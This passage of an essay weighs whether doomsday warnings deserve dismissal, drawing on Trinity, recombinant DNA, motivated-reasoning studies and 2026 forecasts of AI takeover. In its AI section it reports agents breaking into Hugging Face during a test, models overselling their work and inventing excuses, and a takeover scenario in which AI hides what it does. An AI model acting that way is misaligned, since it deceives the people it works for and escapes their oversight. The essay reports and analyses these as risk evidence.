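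Participants later disagreed about how worried anyone had been. Bethe told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that the idea was "absolute nonsense" and never crossed his mind during the test. But the writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had calculated the odds before approving the test. Horgan gives Buck's figure as slightly below one in three million, and others give it as three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the first figure implies about 770 expected deaths and the second about 6,900. The limit of 1,000 expected deaths that Ord and colleagues later supposed for the Large Hadron Collider is between these numbers. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and there had been no chance at all.

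The July 1945 test showed that one bomb of that size didn't ignite the air, but it couldn't show whether bombs a thousand times as powerful would. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they fuse less readily than the report had assumed. In 1979 two American physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way under any circumstances. Even if seawater held twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

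Bethe's confidence that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was justified, but in 1945 nobody had measured the reaction that the risk depended on. Bostrom considers it lucky that physicists miscalculated the power of the Castle Bravo bomb and not the risk of ignition.

### What nuclear weapons did to older forecasts

Between the world wars, politicians and writers predicted that the next great war would end civilisation. They were wrong partly because armies and bombers couldn't kill people quickly enough. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), but none existed yet. By 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them, so that limit no longer applied. Someone who dismissed fears of nuclear war in 1986 because similar predictions from 1925 had failed was relying on a record from a time when the threatened harm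 was physically impossible.

Yet the later forecasts have failed too. Nuclear weapons gave people a new ability to destroy, but whether they use it depends partly on older motives, such as fear and the wish to survive, and the record of past crises is evidence about those. It also depends on technology. Bostrom notes that American war plans favoured striking first in a crisis much more strongly until the mid-1960s, when both sides became able to retaliate after an attack. If missile submarines had been easy to track, the stability this brought might never have come. The nuclear age therefore weakened the part of the case for dismissal that rests on people's limited power to destroy, but left the part that rests on their past restraint largely intact.

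### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and relatives of the bacterium live in the human gut. Berg postponed the experiment after colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the types of experiment that seemed most dangerous.

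About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. They recommended sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outdoors. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976.

The technique was new, since nobody had been able to move chosen genes between distant species before. But the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium survived poorly in the human gut, and in 1979 researchers reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The authorities relaxed the rules, and laboratories did vast numbers of these experiments without any known epidemic.

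The precautions probably don't explain this outcome, because the harm still didn't occur after most of them were lifted. The biologists had mostly feared infections and tumours rather than the end of humanity, so their warning at best loosely resembles a doomsday claim. Still, it shows that leading experts can be right that a technology is new but wrong about the danger. It also shows that a mistaken warning can do little harm when people use the delay to learn more.

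### "This time is different"

Most failed prophets have also said their case was different. Miller's followers had a new calculation, and Ehrlich could point to a world population that was truly unprecedented. Suppose everyone with a true warning says "this time is different", and so do 95% of people with false ones. The statement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 and raises the probability that a warning is true from 0.50% to only 0.53%, so a listener is right to ignore the bare assertion.

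Earlier prophets also said their case was new, so the claim alone should carry little weight, but evidence of a change should still count. If a listener rejected all such evidence because earlier claims had been wrong, no discovery could ever count, and Fermi would have had no reason to look for extra neutrons. People who dismiss a warning are also claiming that nothing relevant has changed and that whatever made the old predictions fail still operates. They should be able to say what it is.

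Three tests make it harder to claim novelty without good grounds. First, whoever issues the warning should name a capacity that no technology in the record had, and that capacity must matter at the step where the old predictions failed. Trains were new, but their speed gave no good reason to expect brain damage. Second, they should show each link from the capacity to the harm, so that specialists can challenge the weakest one. Third, they should name early signs that would be expected if the danger is real and probably wouldn't appear otherwise.

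Early signs are valuable because a warner who names them in advance risks being shown wrong. Suppose a sign has an 80% chance of appearing if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the sign appears, the odds of the danger rise fourfold, so a probability of 0.5% becomes about 2%. If it doesn't appear, the probability falls to about 0.13%.

| Claim | New capacity | Link to the harm | Early signs |
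|---|---|---|---|
| A new date for the rapture | None | None that an unbeliever could check | None |
| Ehrlich's famines, 1970 | None, though the population was at a record level | Broken, because harvests grew faster than he expected | Less food per person worldwide, which did not follow |
| A chain reaction in uranium, 1939 | Neutrons that enter nuclei easily | Each split releases further neutrons | Extra neutrons, which experimenters soon found |
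| Burning of the atmosphere, 1942 | Temperatures without precedent on Earth | Broken, because hot air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it | None before the disaster itself |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Moving chosen genes between species | Weak, because the bacteria survive poorly in people | Illness among laboratory staff, which did not appear |

A claim that passes the tests may still be false, but the old record is no longer a good enough reason to reject it without examining it. The warner is not always at fault when a claim fails the last test. If the air had been able to burn, for example, there would have been no sign before the fire itself. In such a case, the warner can name a measurement that would confirm or refute one of the links, as the Oak Ridge physicists' measurements of nitrogen did, and ask for it before anyone runs the experiment.

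## Telling a prudent filter from motivated dismissal

Some people reject a warning without examining it, even when the danger is new and the record of past predictions no longer covers it. A prudent filterer does this because checking the warning would probably take more effort than it was worth. Motivated dismissal is rejecting a warning because its truth, or what it would require, is unwelcome. Both kinds of people will say that this sort of thing has been predicted for years, so telling them apart requires evidence other than what they say.

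### Fit, reasons and evenness

Arguments about a dismissal tend to run together whether the rule suits its environment, whether the person holds it for reasons that bear on its accuracy, and whether the person applies it evenly to welcome and unwelcome claims. The answers can differ, as they do for these invented people:

| Person | Does the rule suit its environment? | Good reasons? | Even application? |
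|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores every new date for the rapture, because his friends would laugh at him for listening | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spent thirty years checking famine forecasts, found nearly all of them wrong, and now ignores every warning, including one about an engineered virus | No | Yes, though he stretches them | Yes |
| Ignores dated prophecies because of their record, except those from her own church | Yes | Yes | No |

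Someone who dismisses doomsday claims because he fears ridicule will be right about every predicted date for the end of the world, while an honest expert may wrongly dismiss a plague. A reader who only wants to know whether to worry about a particular danger can therefore ignore the dismisser's motives. Those motives matter when deciding whether to rely on that person's next dismissal.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

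Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested whether people deny a problem when they dislike the proposed solution. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy to address it. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' belief was the same either way. In another experiment, on violent home break-ins, people who favoured gun control played down the problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

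These experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. If about 30 Republicans read each version of the climate policy, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 56 percentage points. The gap also has more than one possible explanation, since some Republicans may have believed the forecast more readily because they liked the market remedy.

Even at face value, the figures don't show whether a particular person's doubt is motivated. Among Republicans, 78% doubted the forecast when the remedy was regulation, and 45% did when it was the market remedy. If regulation made no one less likely to doubt the forecast, the change in remedy accounts for 33 of those 78 points, or about 42% of the doubters, and the other 58% would have doubted it under either remedy.

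A change of belief after hearing the remedy can also be reasonable. A reader who sees a forecast next to a tax proposal may infer that campaigners wrote it, and trust it less. The economist Michael Thaler ruled out this kind of explanation in an experiment reported in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). Participants first give a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message that the answer is higher, or lower, than their number, and judge whether it came from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong. By their own estimate, either source would say "higher" half the time, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1. Participants who trust pleasing messages more than unpleasant ones can't be following Bayes's rule.

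Thaler found that people engaged in motivated reasoning on political subjects such as crime, immigration and income mobility. But *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), which uses the same design, found that optimism about the world made almost no difference on non-political subjects. That counts against the popular idea that people reject bad news simply because it is bad, although people may find it harder to stay calm about a prediction of their own death than about a question in an experiment.

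### Messages too dreadful to believe

The popular idea has some experimental support. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, proposed that dire messages about climate change threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by doubting the science. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes one of their two experiments, which had 45 online participants. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", which temporarily strengthened their belief in a just world. The rest unscrambled sentences saying that justice often won't prevail, which temporarily weakened that belief. Both groups then answered questions about their scepticism.

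Dire messages that offered no solution made people who believed strongly in a just world more sceptical, while dire messages that included a solution made them less sceptical. Neither effect appeared among people who believed in it only weakly.

With 22 or 23 people in each half, however, an experiment can reliably detect only a large difference of about 0.85 standard deviations. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, 2021) called the original studies underpowered, or too small to test the idea properly, and planned replications with 6,860 people. A related study found that people who defend the existing order stop resisting environmental measures presented as patriotic. Other researchers repeated that study and published their results as *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect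 the Environment*. The 2011 experiments therefore suggest one reason some people dismiss doomsday claims, but they are too weak to justify telling a sceptic that he can't face the truth.

### Not wanting to know

Research on information avoidance is closer to the dismissal rule because it concerns people who decline to look. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews this work and distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. Rational inattention means ignoring information because attention is limited, as a prudent filterer does. Active avoidance means knowing that the information exists and being unwilling to take it even if it were free.

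One experiment offered people free tests for two types of herpes virus. To avoid learning the result, 5% gave up $10 when the test was for the milder type, and 16% did when it was for the type most participants considered more serious. A wish to save time or money can't explain a refusal that costs the person $10. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never returned for the result, and 23% of these said they were afraid of it. That is about 4% of everyone tested. Most of those who didn't return gave a different reason, though some of them may have hidden their fear.

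People can also avoid a conclusion while appearing to listen. In experiments from 1967, participants heard speeches through static that they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed more eagerly during a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than during one asserting it, and non-smokers did the reverse. In a later study, negotiators read the papers of a legal case and were paid for accurately predicting the judge's ruling. Those who learned before reading which side they would represent made far more biased predictions than those who learned afterwards.

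Golman and colleagues add that people who refuse information for another reason may claim, even to themselves, that it would take too much time or money to get. "I don't have time to read every doomsday report" can be such an excuse, but it can also be true. Golman and colleagues also don't regard avoidance as always harmful or irrational. A reader who can do nothing about an engineered virus may be happier not reading about it. That is a fair reason not to read the report, but not a reason to call it false.

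### Biases towards alarm

People may deny a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy, or exaggerate it because they like the remedy. Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, call the second tendency solution attraction. In four experiments, they paired issues that had not previously divided liberals and conservatives with a liberal or conservative solution, and the two groups began to disagree about how serious the issues were. If a global catastrophe seems to call for stronger international government, people who have always wanted that may find the threat easier to believe in, and nationalists may find it harder.

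Alarming messages also spread easily. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared climate messages among more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Dire messages raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12%, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). But sharing is a poor sign of concern. Members of the team, writing in Resilience, imagined somebody who posts catastrophic memes and otherwise lies on the couch, and said this was "pretty much what we found". If frightening claims spread further than dull ones of equal merit, the warnings that reach a listener will be more frightening than the evidence behind them justifies, which is a reason to filter them.

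Alarm can bring status and meaning as well as attention. The first person to see a danger becomes important if others come to agree, and members of a small group can find purpose in believing that they alone understand the future, as Dorothy Martin's followers did. These motives are harder to measure than financial ones. The University of Wollongong's *Many fear the worst for humanity* describes people as always susceptible to apocalyptic visions, especially in times of rapid change.

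The expectation that the world will end extends beyond small groups. When the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans, about a third agreed that the world would end in their lifetime, as UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* reports. The researchers recruited from six groups (Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people), so the national share may differ. Billet told DW that by the end of the world some people mean human extinction and others mean a collapse or transformation of civilisation, sometimes one that leads to a utopia.

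In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet and his colleagues report that beliefs about the end of the world predicted how people perceived global risks and whether they would support extreme action against them. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* says that someone who thinks humans are bringing on the end through climate change will react very differently to environmental policy than someone who thinks divine prophecy controls the end. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, also reports that the details of people's beliefs help predict whether they want to prevent a crisis or ignore it. A survey like this can't show that the beliefs cause the reactions, but it does show that a listener may dismiss a doomsday claim because he already believes in a different one.

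Scott Alexander argues in his essay on the coffee argument that if one side says people are known to worry too much, the other can say people are known to ignore danger. Working out which bias to correct for is then as hard as the original question. Naming a bias gives the direction of a possible error, but correcting for it also requires knowing how large the error is in a particular person.

It may also be wrong to assume that anyone's reasoning is motivated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On whether AI threatens human existence, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and rarely over current facts. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argue as they do, and wishful thinking can easily influence a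 forecast. Still, we would expect the two sides to disagree over forecasts if both were sincere.

### Five tests

The main question is whether the person would still have dismissed the warning if its truth and its remedy had been welcome. Nobody can observe that directly, but some of the person's other behaviour provides indirect evidence.

| Test | A prudent filterer | A motivated dismisser |
|---|---|---|
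| Do they dismiss doomsday claims that suit their politics? | Dismisses these as well | Finds reasons to take these seriously |
| Did they reject the claim before or after hearing the remedy? | Gives the same probability either way | Starts doubting when the remedy comes up |
| Can they name evidence that would make them look? | Names something that could turn up in time | Names nothing, or only the catastrophe itself |
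| Does their confidence match the class they chose? | Says "probably false" if the record supports no more | Says "certainly false" and changes the class when challenged |
| Do they apply the rule to forecasts of salvation? | Doubts those with an equally bad record | Welcomes them unexamined |

The most direct test of motivated dismissal is to compare how someone treats politically welcome and unwelcome doomsday claims, but it needs several cases. Suppose a fair-minded person dismisses 90% of all doomsday claims, whatever their politics. There is a 41% chance that he takes at least one of five welcome claims seriously, so an opponent who searches his old articles will often find one case that looks like bias. The welcome claims may also have had better evidence. Equal treatment doesn't show that a rule is useful either, since someone who dismisses every claim treats both sides equally but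 misses any real threat.

When someone rejects a warning after hearing the proposed remedy, the timing misleads a judge who confuses belief with willingness to act. If the remedy turns out to cost ten times as much as expected, a prudent person may rightly go from supporting action to opposing it. Their estimate of the probability should not change, unless the remedy reveals something about the warner, such as a product to sell. People often say "I don't buy it" whether they doubt the warning or oppose the remedy, so it helps to ask them for a probability. Readers can test themselves by writing one down before they read the recommendations.

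Asking what evidence would change someone's mind can be unfair to laypeople. They may not know what a virologist would find worrying, though they can still say "if the health ministry's own experts were divided, I'd read it". A motivated person can also name a condition that he knows will never be met. One remedy is to offer a one-page summary, which takes little effort to read, from a specialist the person already trusts. Anyone who was only short of time should be willing to read it. A person who still refuses looks more like the people who gave up $10 to avoid a test result, though he may just be tired of being asked.

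A person's confidence is easy to compare with the record of doomsday claims, since even 200 failures can't justify certainty. But people exaggerate in conversation, and "no chance" may mean "I wouldn't bet on it". Others have a separate reason to be sure, just as a physicist can reject a perpetual-motion machine without counting earlier failures.

A person who dismisses doom because sweeping predictions fail should also doubt promises that some invention will soon end hunger, disease or ageing. The consequences of error don't justify doubting only the doom, since wrongly ignoring a catastrophe is usually worse than celebrating a cure too late. Some hopeful forecasts do belong to a class with a good record, though. Health workers promised to eradicate smallpox and did so, and trusting vaccine programmes for that reason isn't inconsistent.

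People who believe a warning should apply the same tests to themselves, in reverse. They can ask whether they found the danger more plausible after learning that addressing it would require a policy they already supported.

### A columnist and a wheat fungus

Suppose a team of plant scientists warns that a new fungus has a 2% chance of destroying most of the world's grain for several years and starving a large part of humanity. They want an international agency with the power to stop shipments of grain and seed. A newspaper columnist who has defended free trade for twenty years replies that experts have been promising famine since 1970, that there is "no chance" of this one, and that she won't waste an afternoon on the report.

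A reader wonders whether a columnist's dismissal of doomsday claims is prudent or motivated, so the reader looks through her old columns and writes to her. The last column of the table gives the reader's rough estimate of how many times more probable each finding is if her dismissal is motivated than if it is prudent.

| Test | Finding | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Two years ago she dismissed a claim, popular in her own party, that falling birth rates would end civilisation | 0.5 |
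| Remedy | In spring she called the team's first paper, which proposed no remedy, "worrying" | 2 |
| Evidence | She would read the report if the fungus appeared on a second continent | 0.5 |
| Confidence | A few failed famine forecasts can't support "no chance" | 1.5 |
| Salvation | Last year she announced, on the strength of a company's press release, that gene-edited crops would end hunger within a decade | 2 |

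If the reader began at even odds, multiplying the ratios gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability that her dismissal is motivated. But each finding has another explanation. Her overconfidence and her faith in a press release may only show that she writes in a hurry. If so, they aren't evidence about her motive, and the probability falls to 33%. On the other hand, the fungus might be impossible to stop by the time it reached a second continent, and she may know that. If the reader gives her no credit for naming this condition and keeps the other ratios, the probability rises to 75%. Another laboratory has also failed to repeat one of the team's results since the spring, which could be the real reason she changed her mind.

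The reader can say only that the columnist's dismissal may well be motivated, but the decision about the fungus doesn't depend on her motive. The scientists describe a mechanism that others can check, and specialists haven't rejected it, so under the three-question tree the claim deserves a full inquiry. The columnist hasn't read the report, so her verdict adds no evidence beyond the record of old famine forecasts.

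## The steps applied to warnings of AI catastrophe

In the autumn of 2026 several leading AI researchers said how likely they thought their technology was to kill or overpower humanity soon. Unlike most doomsday claims, many of their warnings included both a probability and a date, so a listener can apply the steps to them one at a time.

### What the warners predicted

In September Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who publicly backed Jacob Coxon, himself estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years. Wennerberg quotes his post. In October the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but gave no time frame.

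Two shorter-range warnings followed in November. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to keep AI under control, estimated a "maybe" 20% chance that misaligned AI will stop people living normally within a year, because they are dead or enslaved or because of side effects such as a major war (Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*). Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking for himself, put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

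The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows the work. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, so they aren't doomsday claims in themselves. But the group adds that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position.

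| Warner | Predicted event | Probability | Date for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | September 2036 |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% | None |
| Shlegeris | Misaligned AI ends normal life | Maybe 20% | November 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takes over | Nearer 10% than 1% | November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher exists | "Likely" | End of 2027 |

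Averaging these figures would be a mistake because they describe different events. Shlegeris's prediction could come true through a war that left most people alive, and an AI could take over without killing anyone. Another common warning is conditional. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that if researchers build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything) with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. No one can score that claim until someone builds superintelligence.

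### The case for dismissing them

Mueller is right that nobody can refute Hubinger's figure before 2036, or Irving's at any time. Shlegeris and Christiano each chose a single year, which makes their forecasts only slightly easier to refute. A listener who starts out evenly split between Shlegeris's 20% and no danger at all should still have 44% confidence in Shlegeris's figure after a quiet year. If Shlegeris repeated the forecast every year, it would take 14 quiet years in a row before the chance of such a run, by his own figure, fell below 5%.

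The capability forecasts are a much better test. Suppose the group's "likely" means a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives by the end of 2027, and a sceptic puts the chance at only 5%. A listener who began evenly split between the two views should give the group's view a 92% chance of being right if it arrives and 30% if it doesn't. The result would show who understands AI progress, but not whether such an AI is deadly. A deliberate slowdown would invalidate the test, because the group assumed there wouldn't be one.

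In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have no sound way to estimate the probability of human extinction by AI. No past events are similar enough for forecasters to calculate a frequency. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from tested laws, but AI researchers have no such theory. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and none of them has a record of judging events this rare that others could check.

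In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to expect AI to go reasonably well. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because businesses and public bodies took that long to adopt them. If AI spreads as slowly, people would have time to find and correct faults, and to stay in control through audits, monitoring and limits on what a system is allowed to do.

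Their objection to the numbers is convincing for exact figures. Christiano put the one-year risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% in September, according to Dellinger, and two months later he put the risk of a takeover at about 10%. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years on one occasion and a risk of more than 50% on another. But nobody can know that the probability is tiny without being able to estimate it.

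The comparison with electricity gives a reason to expect a low probability of catastrophe, but it is weakest inside the AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish it, without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor reached their view by studying the warnings, so someone who relies on them is trusting one side of a dispute among specialists, which is more defensible than dismissing the claim unheard.

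### Whether AI warners have cried wolf before

At the round table where Sarah Guo spoke about trains, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a problem with crying wolf, because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. Hastings-Woodhouse asked people on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. Nobody sent one that met her standard. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and her followers lean towards her side, so this was a weak search. But the critics she had quoted didn't cite such a prediction either. They mostly pointed to other things:

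| Alleged false alarm | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI called its 2019 model GPT-2 too dangerous to release | It delayed the release over misinformation and other misuse, not extinction |
| Public letters and articles of 2023 warned of disaster from existing models | They asked for a pause or for more attention to the risk, and set no date for a disaster |
| Hinton raised the alarm in 2023 and nothing happened | He expected smarter-than-human AI in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043 |
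| The Future Society, a policy group, set its danger line too low in 2023 | It said models above a certain size could threaten humanity if seriously misaligned, when companies had already released some that large |
| The protest group StopAI said any model above that size might suddenly cause extinction | Hastings-Woodhouse couldn't confirm that the group had said this |

The Future Society made a mistake, as Hastings-Woodhouse accepts, but it was proposing a rule, not predicting a disaster. If StopAI said what critics report, that is the closest case to a false alarm about extinction. Exaggeration happens on a smaller scale too. One researcher complained that a popular social media account had made his laboratory result sound as if an AI had tried to escape in real use, although another reader thought the account had quoted him fairly.

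Older forecasts about AI have failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty, expected nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom) to arrive by 2010 and probably wipe out humanity, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel recalled in a 2022 essay. The failure of this dated doomsday claim is a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence and a weaker reason to discount that of people he influenced.

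The record of AI doomsday claims is short. It contains at least one clear failure and no successes, and the dates for most of the claims haven't arrived yet. Hastings-Woodhouse, who is among those giving the warnings, says critics may fairly accuse them of crying wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared by about the start of 2035.

### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked sooner than forecasts of extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-range questions) estimated the risks to humanity. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

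In 2025 the institute checked the questions whose deadlines had passed. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the specialists. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, a result to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three others about AI test scores, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and the specialists 24.6%.

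This doesn't show that the specialists are right about extinction. The four questions all depended on the same burst of progress, so they amount to little more than one test. Across all the questions that had come due, which covered many subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear connection with how likely they thought extinction was. The results do count against dismissing AI warnings on the grounds that AI always disappoints, because the people with the best general records underestimated AI progress in this tournament.

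The AI Futures Project has made errors in both directions. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, described in detail how AI might become superhuman in 2027. A note added that November explained that 2027 had been the authors' most likely single year for this, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on the quantities they could measure. They later revised this figure to about 75%.

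After that the group's forecasts turned out too slow. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would give up all its human programmers to keep had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their original method had "huge weaknesses", such as not knowing how long a task an AI must be able to complete to replace a programmer. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they believe had occurred by November.

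The AI Futures Project has moved its dates earlier as well as later, explained which measurements led it to do so, and published grades of its own forecasts. Miller's followers also chose new dates, but only after the old ones had passed. Still, the project's forecasts can shift by a year or more within months, so "2027" is best treated as one plausible year among several.

### The signs as of late 2026

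The clearest sign in favour of the warnings is the speed of AI research. In November METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would put it five months ahead of the story in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* set out its sequence of events in advance, so the measurement is better evidence than a sign picked out afterwards. Christiano also points to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month.

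AI models have also shown signs of misbehaviour. In August METR reported on how OpenAI's agents had worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI models that, in everyday use, oversell their work on hard tasks and invent excuses for stopping early. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, Gibbs (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that recent events are "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before something really bad happens.

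These incidents should worry a listener less the more often they would happen even if AI never threatened humanity. Badly secured agents that chase high test scores might break into a company even then, so the likelihood ratio of such a break-in is probably modest. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts think the recorded incidents call for tighter oversight, not panic.

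In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's own risk report. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. A sceptic can fairly cite this verdict about the models of that summer, but it is weak evidence about later ones. The reason for it weakens as the models improve, and METR's November estimate suggests that they are improving faster than before.

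RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90% sure that today's AI systems try to do what developers and users intend on the vast majority of requests. But he puts the risk above 10%, because he fears what an AI might do in the rare exceptions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to him, doubted that exceptions alone could account for so much risk. If RohanS is right, a person who has used an AI model for a year without trouble has learned little about the danger.

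Progress may also slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* suggests that AI may improve more easily up to human level than beyond it, because its training data come from people. AI systems also have very uneven skills and can make elementary mistakes at tasks they otherwise do brilliantly. Mowshowitz, who is worried about AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), and thinks some people are overreacting. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (September 2026) that full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years.

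### Checking the cues and the novelty

These warnings merit a full inquiry on the first two questions of the three-question tree alone. People who give them describe a mechanism in which AI takes over the research that improves AI, becomes more capable than people, and pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Specialists can already check parts of this, such as whether AI is speeding up research and whether models hide what they are doing. Nobody can yet check the last part, that such an AI would defeat every human attempt to stop it.

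Specialists have not largely rejected the claim either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought that people generally overstated those risks, and 35% thought that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they behave badly. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the percentages are rough, but they are good enough to show that specialists are divided.

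Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about the main ideas of AI safety. Only 21% of the whole sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried are also more likely to learn them.

The warnings also do fairly well on novelty. No earlier technology could do the research needed to improve itself. This matters because many older forecasts failed when people found a remedy in time, and a machine that improves itself fast enough might not leave them that time. But a sceptic can reply that building chips and power stations still takes years, and that defenders can use AI too.

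### A sceptic and a worrier do the sums

Suppose a sceptic and a worrier each estimate the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity within ten years. The sceptic compares the claim with all 200 failed doomsday claims from the earlier example, while the worrier compares it with only the ten serious ones. Both then consider pausing development of the most advanced AI, counting the catastrophe as a loss of 100,000. The starting probabilities come from Laplace's rule, and the other inputs are illustrative guesses.

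| Step | Sceptic | Worrier |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 200 failed claims of all kinds | 10 serious failed claims |
| Starting probability | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of the cues | 1.5, since many warners know one another | 3 |
| Probability after the cues | 0.7% | 21% |
| Chance that the old record still applies | 90% | 50% |
| Probability of catastrophe if it doesn't | 1% | 20% |
| **Combined probability** | **0.8%** | **21%** |
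| Cost of a pause, including lost benefits | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of the expected loss a pause would avert | Half | Half |
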